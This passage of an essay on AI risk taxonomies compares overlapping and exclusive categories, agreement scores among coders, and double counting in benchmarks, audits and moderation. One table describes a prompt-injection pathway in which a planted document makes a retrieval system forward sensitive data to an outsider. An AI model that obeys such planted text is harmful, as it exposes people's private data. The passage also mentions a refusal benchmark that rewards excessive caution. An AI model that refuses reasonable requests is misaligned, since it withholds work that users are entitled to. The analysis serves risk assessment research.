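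To analyse interactions, assessors consider aspects in pairs and ask whether the combination creates a new risk, amplifies an existing one or changes its nature. Larger combinations also matter, because advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system could together allow a sophisticated attack that no two of them would allow. The number of such combinations grows quickly, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest starting from known or imagined threats instead of checking every triple.

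They describe each risk as a pathway with six elements. The next table follows their example of an AI system that looks up information in stored documents.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system can add outside documents to its collection |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker could plant a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The system processes and stores the document |
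| Propagation operator (how the risk spreads or changes) | A later query retrieves the document, and the instructions prompt an action nobody intended |
| Hazard close to the harm | The system forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security, where the breach of confidentiality does its damage |

This pathway begins in the capabilities category and ends in the impact domains category, so filing it under only one would hide the other end. Assessors can find it by starting from the ability to add documents and asking what might go wrong, or by starting from a breach of confidentiality and asking what could have caused it. They can then group the finished pathways under different headings for different readers, such as internal safety targets for a developer and legal categories for a regulator, without losing the causal steps.

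Redundancy is the better of the two reasons for overlap. It plausibly helps people notice hazards, although Wisakanto and colleagues offer no trial comparing an overlapping taxonomy with a strict one, and their workbook was still at an early stage of user testing. Interactions between aspects are a weaker reason to let definitions overlap. Reasoning ability, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access are three distinct things, and an attack can use all of them however sharply the taxonomy defines each. Analysts need to be able to connect one scenario to several aspects, and a designer could allow that while keeping the definitions disjoint. This would also reduce the danger of assessing one scenario twice and counting it twice in the total.

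### Labels that occur together and causes

Counting how often labels occur together doesn't show that one thing caused another. Li and colleagues call their analysis "strictly correlative" because incident reports seldom contain enough detail to establish causes. Jiao and colleagues use the term "harm-to-failure pathway" for a harm and a failure recorded in the same incident, and explain that they mean an association. A reader who skips the definition will probably think "pathway" implies a cause.

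Tables of labels can also contain false pairs. An incident with two harms and two failure modes adds four pairs to a table of failures against harms, even if each failure caused only one of the harms. The databases also overrepresent some combinations because they rely on news reports. When a user notices a false answer and ignores it, journalists usually have nothing to report. The false answers that reach a database are mostly those that somebody believed, so false output and overreliance will occur together more often there than in everyday use.

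This objection is right about anyone who infers a cause from a table alone. But it doesn't favour single labels, because a table of one failure against one harm is just as correlational and has fewer associations to investigate. When Li and colleagues make a causal claim, about the false court filings, they base it on what happened in those cases. The labels helped to identify the group, and reading the reports then showed that a lawyer's check would have stopped the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues' pathways go further by recording which event is supposed to lead to which, so others can challenge each link.

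### Labels that coders attach too freely

If coders can add labels freely, they may add ones that barely apply. Suppose that in the example of 100 incidents they wrongly add "overreliance" to ten that involve only false output. Overreliance rises from 40 incidents to 50, and the overlap rises from 25 to 35. The overlap expected by chance is now 30, so the ten wrong labels alone make the two failures seem associated.

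Something similar probably happened with the incidents involving children. Jiao and colleagues asked their coders to record one harm to an individual and one to the wider population for each incident. They report that individual harms are frequently linked to population-level ones, but in their data all 1,219 incidents with an individual harm also have a population-level one. A link with no exceptions is more likely to come from the coding form than from the incidents themselves. The codes for the fourteen-year-old's suicide include "damage to public health", and those for the handcuffed student include "erosion of due process". Both codes are defensible, but by that standard almost any harm to one child would count as a harm to society.

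Li and colleagues also coded some harms that may not have occurred. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had suffered, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they coded the incident as though that had been the wrong decision. Their limit of two harms per incident curbs this tendency but also excludes any real third harm.

Stricter definitions are a better remedy. Richards and colleagues applied their label for harm to nature only to explicit harm, such as a monitoring system that failed to spot rhino poachers. All AI use has some environmental cost, so without that restriction the label would have fitted all 962 incidents and distinguished none of them. CSET similarly requires coders to have clear evidence before they mark discrimination. The objection is therefore serious when coders are expected to fill in every box,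 but much weaker when they have to justify each label.

### How much separate facets recover

A defender of single labels can accept most of this and still propose classifying each incident by several facets, such as failure, harm and victim, with one label per facet. Researchers could then compare failures with harms, or harms with victims, and the counts for each facet would still add up to the number of incidents.

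Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, needed only one risk type per incident to find that companies disclose some kinds of risk to investors far more often than others. They gathered 9,001 incidents and used language models to assign each incident one of the 24 MIT risk types, along with separate labels for who suffered, where the harm arose and which organisation provided or deployed the system. They then checked whether the companies involved had warned investors about that type of risk in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to the information that a society relies on.

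The overall figure is more sensitive to the rule. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the risk type before or after the incident. An incident that fits two types counts as missed if the company warned only about the type that the coder didn't choose. A second label could only lower the 50%, since it would give each incident another chance of a match. It couldn't lower the share below 26%, the share that would remain if a warning about any AI harm counted as a match. When Allmendinger and colleagues used the seven broad MIT domains in place of the 24 types, the share fell to 42%. Companies leave many AI harms out of their filings under all these rules, but the figure of half depends on the coding.

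Chin uses seven facets to describe risks that have not yet occurred. They include whether a risk is intentional, whether it stems from a system's competence or its failure, and whether its effects are direct or follow from earlier effects. Chin uses these facets to find safeguards that suit a whole class of risks, such as better access control wherever misuse is deliberate. But the facets don't give the order of events, so Chin relies on causal pathways to find where someone could interrupt a particular risk.

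Facets recover most comparisons between lists, but not combinations within a list, such as hallucination with improper use, or loss of liberty with distress. The MIT AI Incident Tracker has this limitation only for risks, since it rates all 13 harms for every incident but records a single risk subdomain. On the figures from Li and colleagues, recording one failure mode and one harm per incident would have preserved all the failure codes for at least 441 of the 499 incidents, but all the harm codes for only about 196. This is a good reason to allow several harms per incident. Fewer incidents support allowing several failure modes, but they include the false court filings and, in the wider databases, wrongful arrests like Williams's.

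A single label can lose information even when a question seems to have one natural answer. Li and colleagues recorded one type of output for each system, labelling 219 as text, 93 as image, 76 as video and 49 as audio. They labelled the other 62 "multimodal", which doesn't show whether a system combined text with pictures or a cloned face with a cloned voice.

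## Whether coders agree more under one rule than the other

Limiting coders to one label loses some information, but that might be acceptable if they classified incidents more consistently. Defenders of exclusive categories expect this because two coders have fewer chances to differ on one choice than on 24 yes-or-no judgments. Some people also tick every box that might apply while others tick only the obvious one, and a one-label limit removes that source of disagreement.

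The opposite argument starts from incidents that fit two categories equally well. Suppose two coders read the file on Robert Williams, and both conclude that the software gave a false match and that the detectives relied on it too much. If each has to choose one label, with no rule for choosing, one may pick unreliable output and the other overreliance. The database will then show a disagreement even though the coders agree about what happened.

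The first argument concerns incidents where coders disagree about whether a category applies, and the second concerns incidents where they agree that several do. Which rule gives more consistent results therefore depends on how common each kind of incident is and how researchers score agreement.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two coders gave the same answer. This can look impressive when one answer is very common. If two coders each call 90 of 100 incidents harmful and pick them at random, they will still match on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

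κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for coders who do no better than chance, like the two in the example.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score a lot. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for language models that act as mental health counsellors, compared a model's verdicts on up to 100 conversations with those of two experts. Raw agreement was 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387. By kappa's formula, chance alone would have produced between 64% and 80% agreement, presumably because most of the conversations were harmful.

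Kappa in its usual form needs one label per coder for each item. Krippendorff's alpha also works for sets of labels, because the researcher decides how far apart two answers are:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between different coders' answers to the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between answers picked at random from the whole dataset. For single labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For sets of labels, the distance can be 1 minus the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number at least one of them chose.

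MASI, short for "measuring agreement on set-valued items", multiplies the Jaccard index by a second factor. The second factor is 1 if the two sets of labels are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share no labels.

### Five scores for one disagreement

Suppose the first coder sees categories A and B in an incident, and the second sees only A. They share one label out of two, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/2. MASI multiplies this by 2/3 because the second coder's set is a subset of the first's, which gives 1/3. If each had to choose one label, the second would choose A. The first might also choose A, which would give full agreement, or B, which would give none.

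| Way of scoring the pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Identical sets count as 1, anything else as 0 | 0 |
| MASI | 0.33 |
| Jaccard | 0.5 |
| Share of 24 yes-or-no answers that match | 0.96 |
| One label each | 0 or 1 |

Every row describes the same two opinions, so a researcher could make agreement on multi-label coding look very poor or nearly perfect by choosing the measure. The choice matters more as the list of categories gets longer. If two coders agree on each of 24 yes-or-no questions 97% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across questions, they will choose identical sets of categories for only 48% of incidents.

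Correcting for chance doesn't make the scores comparable, because the two measures still count partial matches differently. A kappa of 0.7 for single labels and an alpha of 0.7 for sets of labels compared by Jaccard distance don't mean that the two groups of coders were equally consistent.

### Ways to break a tie

Under a one-label rule, whether the coders in this example agree may depend on how they handle ties. The table also includes the case where both coders see both categories.

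| Tie rule | Both see A and B | One sees A and B, the other only A |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant category | They may differ | They may differ |
| Fixed order, A before B | They agree | They agree |
| Fixed order, B before A | They agree | They differ |
| Earliest cause | They agree if they put the causes in the same order | They agree if the first coder thinks A came first |
| Residual category for mixed cases | They agree | They differ |

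The "most relevant" rule, which MIT's coders follow for risk domains, lets the label reflect what matters most in each case. Coders probably agree least under this rule, because it leaves so much to their judgment.

A fixed order of precedence removes that judgment. Coders who agree on which categories fit an incident will assign it the same label. If they disagree about which categories fit, their labels differ only when they disagree about the highest-ranked one. But consistent labels aren't necessarily useful. Alphabetical order would also settle every tie, even though it has nothing to do with the incidents.

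The earliest-cause rule resembles the one for death statistics, which works fairly well because doctors set out the chain of conditions on the certificate. News reports seldom give such a chain for an AI failure. The earliest cause of the Williams arrest might be the missing police policy or, if the coder goes back to the software's design, its weakness with dark images. The rule doesn't specify how far back to go. Jiao and colleagues instead record the failure closest to the harm, so coders at least know where to start. In the Williams case, though, the closest failure could be the supervisor's approval of the warrant request, and the label would then leave out the software.

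A residual category such as "Other" lets coders record that a case is mixed. In the worked example, it also guarantees that the coders disagree, because the one who noticed an additional cause has to drop A, the label they had agreed on.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor gives each event the most common classification among its news articles, so two articles about a hazard outvote one about an incident. This majority vote gives a definite answer in such cases, but the result reflects the amount of coverage rather than the harm. For example, two early warnings about a faulty product could outvote a later report that somebody was hurt.

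### Agreement among human coders

The MIT Repository can't show whether coders agree more under one rule than the other, because only one reviewer coded each risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that coding in duplicate would reduce bias and error, and they leave a test with outside coders to future work. They report that two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records when deciding which documents to include, but that doesn't measure agreement on categories.

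Jiao and colleagues provide better figures for single labels. After a pilot round, two team members independently coded each incident, and the team measured agreement on a random sample of 150. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. Krippendorff recommends drawing firm conclusions only from scores above 0.80 and tentative ones from scores between 0.67 and 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues call all their findings about failure modes provisional. Both scores fell below 0.80 even though the coders had a rule for ties.

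Coders agreed least on neighbouring categories, such as improper and malicious use, or the violation of contextual norms and the breach of rules. The second pair matters a great deal because it contains 625 of the 1,331 incidents. A school's use of AI that is both unsuitable for children and illegal would seem to fit both categories. Letting coders record both, or merging the two, might have removed some of the disagreements, but the published scores don't show how many coders hesitated between two labels and how many considered only one.

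Yes-or-no questions aren't necessarily easier to agree on. The same coders flagged cases where they couldn't confirm from the reports that harm had fully occurred, and kappa for that flag was only 0.58.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by contrast, coders gave each report on an AI model a separate score for each of seven categories, and they agreed fairly well. Alpha was 0.75 for reports from a model's release and 0.83 for later ones, and the coders' scores matched exactly in 333 of 390 paired judgments. People can evidently judge several categories per item without losing consistency, but scoring a report is probably easier than working out why an accident happened.

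*HarmPot* (2024) offers some support for reducing overlap. Annotators rated how much offline harm social media posts might cause, and in the first round, with about 500 posts, their agreement was only 0.25. After the team merged overlapping categories, for example by combining race, ethnicity and nationality into "descent", agreement rose to 0.53. However, the team also added categories and clarified the instructions, and the score measures agreement on how much harm annotators expected, not on which categories they chose. Even if merging caused the whole increase, that would support cleaner definitions, which could help multi-label coders just as much.

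Coders' expertise may affect agreement more than the choice of rule. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders applied a taxonomy of AI security incidents to five cases and reached an average agreement of 0.71. They disagreed most on the fields about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third.

Coders can also disagree about what they are classifying. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch benefits scandal as an event with no clear beginning or end, which could count as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Another entry in the database combines more than a dozen fatal Tesla accidents. Two coders who draw the boundaries of an incident differently may disagree about its causes whichever rule they use. With intangible harms, it is often unclear whether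 the harm happened or merely could have.

Paeth and colleagues say that better definitions, examples and procedures left variation between annotators "reduced but not removed", partly because people bring different cultural and personal experiences to the work. Designers therefore can't promise that exclusive categories will eliminate disagreement.

### Distinct definitions and overlapping cases

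Some designers test whether their categories are distinct by comparing the written descriptions instead of measuring agreement between coders. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* for their taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work, which has 15 categories and 44 subcategories. They measured the similarity of every pair of categories on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to words that are distinctive of a category, and the average was 0.01. They also applied the Jaccard index to the words in each pair of subcategory descriptions, and 99.9% of pairs scored below their overlap threshold of 0.30.

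Since "skill erosion" and "deskilling" mean much the same but are worded differently, the researchers then used a language model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The average similarity was 0.24.

These are good tests for accidental synonyms, but a case can still fit two categories. A nurse who has stopped checking an agent's advice and follows a wrong recommendation is an example of both "erroneous actions" and "capability erosion", however different the definitions are. The average overlap can also be low even when a few pairs overlap heavily.

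La Malfa and colleagues also asked 26 workers to classify five risks each under three taxonomies, choosing the best category or "no good fit". The reported success rates of 96% to 98% appear to measure how often workers found a category, not how often two workers chose the same one. Under MIT's domains, 52% of their choices were "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". If two people each assigned 52% of risks to that category at random, they would both choose it for about 27% of risks, so raw agreement could be fairly high by chance alone.

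### Language models as coders

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that the language model behind its incident tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it lists the supporting article as forthcoming. Its published evidence is the June 2026 trial, in which two experts and the eight models classified the same ten incidents. For ratings on ordered scales, the team measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The experts' agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act. Several models did at least as well on harm severity. Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts on every taxonomy after the team clarified the instructions for the EU levels.

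Matching the experts is a weak test when they agree with each other at only 0.31. The comparison also favours the models because the team scored them against the labels the experts settled on after discussion. Suppose each expert is right about 80% of incidents and their mistakes rarely coincide, so they agree on about 64%. If their discussion always produces the right answer, a model that is right 70% of the time will agree with the consensus more often than the experts agreed with each other.

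The sample also had only ten incidents, so reclassifying one changes the score for domains by ten percentage points. The team improved its instructions using the same ten incidents on which it reported the results. It plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

The experts chose one EU risk level per incident but rated the severity of ten kinds of harm, and severity is hard to rate even when everyone agrees that a harm occurred. The difference between the two kappas may therefore reflect that difficulty rather than show that single labels are more reliable. Mylius had estimated from spot-checks in 2025 that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

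*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes a fairer comparison between a model and individual people. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. For chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The paper treats the comparison as a sanity check because each topic had at most six pairs of people, and it sets aside one perfect score in case labels had leaked between raters.

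GPT-4o's results suggest that much of the disagreement comes from overlap. Rao and colleagues found that it chose the same domain as the MIT coders for 83% of the Repository's risks. One mismatch concerned an ideal system used for a purpose its creators didn't intend. GPT-4o filed it under malicious use and the human coder under system failures, and both choices are defensible. When the team reviewed GPT-4o's labels for the risks in their own catalog, they judged fewer than 1% to be wrong.

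The catalog and the Repository contain different risks, and reviewers may accept existing labels too readily. Still, we would expect this kind of gap if many risks have more than one acceptable label, because a reviewer can accept any category that fits, while a coder matches an earlier coder only by choosing the same category.

Disagreement among single-label coders can help to find such cases. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models each placed 6,639 incidents in one of 20 categories or marked them "out of scope". Incidents on which the models couldn't agree went into a separate group as ambiguous. If a database keeps the individual votes, readers can see, for example, that two models chose A and one chose B, which recovers some of the information lost in a single label. Rao and colleagues instead ran GPT-4o three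 times and kept the category that appeared at least twice, which makes the final label more stable but removes the evidence that the runs disagreed.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies had coders classify the same incidents under both rules, so the differences between their scores could come from the incidents, the coders or the categories. A direct test would start with perhaps 300 incidents and a fixed summary of each, so that everyone classifies the same event. Researchers would write overlapping and disjoint definitions of the categories, then randomly assign each coder one set of definitions and one rule. Several coders in each group would need to classify every incident, and most should be people who didn't design the taxonomy.

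Coders under the one-label rule would choose either the most relevant label or the first that fits in a fixed order of precedence. Coders under the multi-label rule would choose every label that fits. To put the results on one scale, researchers could use the same fixed order to reduce each multi-label answer to one label, then calculate kappa for each group. They could also split each group's coders in half and compare the category rankings from the two halves, since many users of a database care more about stable rankings than about individual labels.

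If coders agree more on the labels derived from their sets than on labels they choose as "most relevant", having to choose adds noise. If they agree less, the extra yes-or-no judgments are probably causing more disagreement than the ties. If disjoint definitions help equally under both rules, designers should spend their time on definitions. With 300 incidents and raw agreement near 70%, the margin of error for one pair of coders would be about 5 percentage points either way, compared with about 28 for ten incidents.

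## Tests, scores and totals that need each item counted once

An incident with three correct labels is counted three times when someone adds up the categories, so the total can be misleading even if coders agree on every label. Evaluators similarly want to avoid testing one risk twice under different names, and to be sure that bad scores for privacy and security reflect two weaknesses rather than one. Exclusive categories seem to prevent both kinds of double counting, which is one of the most practical arguments for them.

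### Adding up scores and probabilities

Suppose a benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing models) has ten prompts about privacy and ten about security. Five prompts belong to both categories, so there are 15 in all. A model fails the five shared prompts and passes the rest. Its failure rate is 50% in each category, so the average of the two is also 50%, but it failed only a third of the prompts.

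If the evaluator allows only one category per prompt, the failures add up correctly, but someone has to decide where the shared prompts belong. If all five go under privacy, the model looks safe on security because it passes every prompt left there. The evaluator could instead keep both category scores and calculate the overall rate from the list of 15 prompts, which corrects the total without hiding the security failures.

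Adding probabilities causes a similar error. Suppose an assessor gives each of two risks a 10% chance of occurring within a year, with a 6% chance that both occur. The 6% is part of both 10% figures, so adding them counts it twice. The chance of at least one is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 10% + 10% − 6% = 14%

An assessor who knows only that two risks each have a 10% chance of occurring can't calculate the chance that at least one will occur. It would be 10% if the risks always occurred together, 19% if they were independent and 20% if they never occurred together.

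Exclusive categories don't solve this problem. A privacy leak and a biased hiring decision can have definitions that don't overlap, and a company can still suffer both in the same year. Adding the chances of two events gives the chance of at least one only if the events are mutually exclusive, which in probability theory means they can't both happen. The assessor could divide the outcomes into mutually exclusive ones, with a 4% chance of only the leak, a 4% chance of only the biased decision and a 6% chance of both. These add up to 14%, but the assessor still needs the 6% to work them out.

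The 20% is still useful for estimating how many occurrences to expect. Among 100 similar companies, the assessor should expect about 20, spread over 14 companies. If each occurrence costs $1 million, adding the two risks gives the correct expected loss of $200,000 per company. But if the two risks are "privacy leak" and "cyber attack", and the 6% represents a single $1 million loss that fits both names, the expected loss is only $140,000. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the labels describe separate losses before adding them.

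### How probabilistic risk assessment reaches a total

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let categories overlap in their risk assessment framework, so assessors may well come across the same scenario twice. They mostly avoid double counting by not adding the results together.

To estimate how likely a scenario is, assessors break it into steps and multiply their probabilities. For misuse, they might multiply the chance that the system has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone would then misuse it, and the chance that the misuse would cause harm. They then assign the scenario one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, severe harm (at least 700 deaths or $7 billion in damage) with a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is level 5.

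The workbook that accompanies the framework reports the highest risk level in each group of aspects. Its overall figure is the highest level anywhere in the assessment. Neither figure is corrected for overlap or needs to be, because entering the same scenario twice can't raise a maximum. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum over an average to avoid diluting the worst risks.

However, taking the maximum also keeps separate risks from adding up. Suppose assessors find ten unrelated scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of severe harm. Each is at level 5, so the overall level is also 5. But the chance that at least one happens is about 4.9%, which the same table would put at level 6. With many such scenarios, the maximum could seriously understate the danger.

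Double counting is still possible in the workbook's count of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, where a scenario that assessors reached by two routes could appear twice. Wisakanto and colleagues also suggest that insurers could use the estimates to calculate premiums. An insurer has to estimate losses across all scenarios, so the maximum wouldn't be enough, and duplicates would make the premium too high.

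Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of each event depends on others, could properly account for the overlap by including the 6% chance that two risks occur together. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend them for clusters of related scenarios, but leave simpler and more standard ways of building them to future work.

### DriveSafe's refusal rates

DriveSafe, the taxonomy for driving assistants, has a much simpler test, with one prompt for each of its 129 risks. Kumar and colleagues tried to make each prompt target only one risk. The prompts invite unsafe answers, so a model passes if it refuses or steers the driver towards something safer. Two reviewers judged every response.

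The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused. Developers have since released much more capable models, and Kumar and colleagues say they don't intend the results as a ranking, so the figures are mainly useful for examining the method.

| Model | Technical | Business | Societal | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku | 54.8% | 66.7% | 85.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 19.4% | 16.7% | 42.9% | 20% |
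| Gemma2-9B-IT | 58.1% | 50% | 28.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 25.8% | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instant | 38.7% | 33.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 19.4% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 10% |

Kumar and colleagues don't say how many prompts each column represents, but the percentages suggest possible numbers. Every technical score is a multiple of 1/31, every business score of 1/12 and every societal score of 1/7. The ethical scores are multiples of 1/10, except for Llama's. Groups of 31, 12, 7 and 10 prompts would total only 60, fewer than half of the 129.

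Larger groups could produce the same percentages, but so many scores would be unlikely to reduce to fractions with such small denominators by chance. The full list of risks in the appendix doesn't explain the difference, because it has more than 12 business risks, more than 7 societal ones and more than 10 ethical ones. Llama's ethical score may be a copying error, because it equals one seventh, which is impossible with ten prompts, and is identical to Llama's societal score.

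If the groups really were this small, one response would change a societal score by 14 percentage points and a technical score by only 3. GPT-4o-Mini's 0% on societal risks may be less alarming than it looks, because a model that refused a third of such prompts in the long run would still refuse none of seven about 6% of the time.

The scores would also depend heavily on where each risk is filed. "Imprecise Risk Communication" would fit equally well under Business. If Kumar and colleagues had put it there, DeepSeek-Chat's societal score would have changed from three out of seven (43%) to either two out of six (33%) or three out of six (50%), depending on whether the model refused that prompt.

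Even when each prompt belongs to only one domain, there is more than one way to calculate an overall score. If the inferred group sizes are right, GPT-4o-Mini refused 14 of the 60 prompts and DeepSeek-Chat refused 13, which puts GPT-4o-Mini slightly ahead. But if we average the four domain scores, DeepSeek-Chat leads 25% to 20%, because the average gives seven societal prompts as much weight as 31 technical ones.

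DriveSafe's partition also doesn't prevent a test from counting the same weakness more than once. It has four entries for unexplained output, so a test with one prompt per risk would count that weakness four times, even though it used each prompt only once.

Some of the risks need a different test. One of the technical risks, "Excessive Caution from Rule-Based Filters", is that a model refuses reasonable requests. Kumar and colleagues treat refusal as the correct response to every prompt, so a model with this fault would get credit for refusing. A total is useful only if a pass means something similar for each item.

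### Dividing risks by how auditors test them

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) lists 70 specific risks, each meant to suit a single test procedure. Auditors at the company Eticas split any risk that would need two test methods and merge two risks if they would always test them together. This rule would help with both problems, since excessive caution and unsafe advice would be separate risks, and DriveSafe's four entries for unexplained output would probably become one.

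Eticas sells audits, so it has a commercial interest in presenting its taxonomy as the one that works in practice. It publishes 32 of the taxonomy's 70 risks and keeps most of its test designs and grading thresholds private. The one example it discloses in full, on leaks of personal information, is therefore the best evidence of how its grading works.

The taxonomy lists several mechanisms under each risk, or ways the risk can occur. Leaks can occur through disclosure, in which a model reveals personal data that somebody gave it earlier in use, or through memorization, in which it reproduces data from its training. A third mechanism, contamination between customers, has no test yet, and Eticas shows it as an empty slot so that readers can see the gap.

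Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate the grading with published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on the public benchmark DecodingTrust. The tests measured how often the model revealed an email address from text it had been given. Some of the tests first showed it examples of a model disclosing such information.

| Examples shown first | Disclosure rate | Severity (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
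| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The highest severity sets the grade, so the model gets an E, the worst available. Adding the rates would give a meaningless 135%, because these are three tests of one risk. The average of 45% would hide the most useful finding, that the model resisted a simple request but failed after a little encouragement. Auditors also note how widespread the problem is, in this case "SYSTEMIC", because two of the three tests reached at least severity 3.

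The thresholds differ between mechanisms. Disclosure reaches severity 5 at a rate of 60%, and memorization at 30%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues set the memorization threshold lower because someone whose details were in the training data may have no idea of the exposure, whereas a user who typed in personal data has some. They describe the thresholds as a first attempt.

Eticas doesn't seem to apply its splitting rule strictly. It treats disclosure and memorization as one risk, though they need different prompts, data and thresholds, which sounds like two test methods. This has little effect on the grade for that risk, since the worst result would be the same either way. But Eticas grades a whole category, such as privacy, by starting from the worst risk and adjusting for how many of the others are also a concern. If it split disclosure and memorization into two risks, a model that failed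 on both could get a worse privacy grade for the same behaviour. The adjustment therefore brings back some of the double counting that taking the worst result avoids.

A grade based on the worst result also depends on how thoroughly the auditors tested the system. GPT-4-0314 would have had a severity of 1 if they had run only the simplest test. Each additional test can only worsen the grade or leave it unchanged, so customers can fairly compare two systems' grades only if both systems faced the same tests.

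### Benchmarks and content classifiers

Benchmark writers can start with a category and write prompts to fit it, so giving each prompt one label is fairly natural. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) starts from 314 specific risks found in 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry group MLCommons, also organises its tests by type of hazard. It uses software to evaluate the responses and converts the results into grades.

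A model's response is harder to confine to one category than the prompt. A prompt about fraud might lead a model to write a convincing scam and include a real person's address. If the benchmark checks only for fraud, its fraud score will be correct, but it will miss the privacy failure. To catch it, an evaluator would have to check the response against the other categories as well.

Some uses of a benchmark, such as finding gaps in coverage, don't involve adding. *AIR-Bench 2024* compared three earlier benchmarks with 45 broader risk categories and found that 21 of the categories appeared in at most one of the benchmarks. Finding these gaps only requires knowing whether each category has a test, so a prompt can cover two categories without distorting the answer.

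Benchmark scores are also a poor basis for adding up probabilities of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that AIR-Bench uses single exchanges with a model and includes no discussion of how its results translate into risk after release. A model that fails 10% of the fraud prompts doesn't have a 10% chance of causing fraud, even if no prompt appears in two categories.

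Designers of content classifiers, which screen text or images for harmful material, can't control what people submit, so they usually allow several labels per item. *Harm categories*, Microsoft's documentation for its content safety service, gives the example of a text that is both sexual and violent. The service rates severity separately for each category. A website might want to send such a text to two teams of reviewers, which would be difficult if the classifier reported only one problem.

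OpenAI offers a similar service, whose model returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category, along with one overall flag (*Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). According to the documentation in OpenAI's code library, the overall flag is positive if any category is. The *Moderation* guide recommends using the overall flag for a first decision and the separate categories for tasks such as keeping records and sending cases to human reviewers.

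This overall flag counts each message once, even when categories overlap. Suppose that of 100 messages, 10 are violent and 10 are sexual, including 6 that are both. The two category counts add up to 20, but the overall flag is positive for 14 messages, which matches the formula for combining probabilities (10% + 10% − 6% = 14%). A developer who wants to know how many messages need attention can count the positive overall flags.

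*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training safer models, uses much the same design. Annotators judged each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, then labeled the pair safe or unsafe overall. In the smaller version of the dataset, 57% of the 30,207 pairs were labeled unsafe, and each pair counts once in that percentage no matter how many harms it contains. Annotators still disagreed on some of the overall labels, agreeing about 82% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

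Gaps between categories are a bigger problem than overlaps for an overall flag, because a harmful message that fits no category will pass as safe. Two classifiers with different lists of categories can therefore disagree about the same message even if both work perfectly. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a way to apply different safety policies to language models, encountered this kind of mismatch when it reused labels from existing datasets. It attributes some of the conflicts to differences between the datasets' categories and the hazards that MLCommons and OpenAI list.

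### Bank losses

Banks have a stronger reason to give each item only one category. Past operational losses can affect how much capital a bank must hold, so errors in the total can be expensive. Operational losses come from failures of people, processes or systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, divides them into seven types: internal fraud; external fraud; employment practices and workplace safety; clients, products and business practices; damage to physical assets; business disruption and system failures; and errors in carrying out transactions.

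Suppose a hacker steals $6 million from a bank and shuts down its payment system, which costs another $4 million. The attack is both external fraud and business disruption. If the bank records the full $10 million under each, the total across the seven types will be $10 million too high. Recording the whole loss under one type keeps the total correct. So does recording $6 million under fraud and $4 million under disruption, which gives managers more detail but only works if the bank can separate the costs.

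The seven types can overlap without causing double counting. The hacker's attack fits two of them, but a rule determines where to record the money. The Basel rules also prevent double counting between operational risk and other kinds of risk. If a bank has already included an operational loss in its credit risk calculation, it leaves that loss out of the operational total.

AI incident databases seldom need this, because most count incidents rather than money. There is no obvious way to add Robert Williams's 30 hours in custody to his daughters' distress, or to say what share of the arrest belongs under overreliance. An insurer that paid for AI failures would be more like the bank.

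### Which purposes need a partition

The next table applies these distinctions to common uses of a risk taxonomy. "Overlap allowed" means an item can have several labels without making the result wrong.

| Purpose | Labels | What prevents a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
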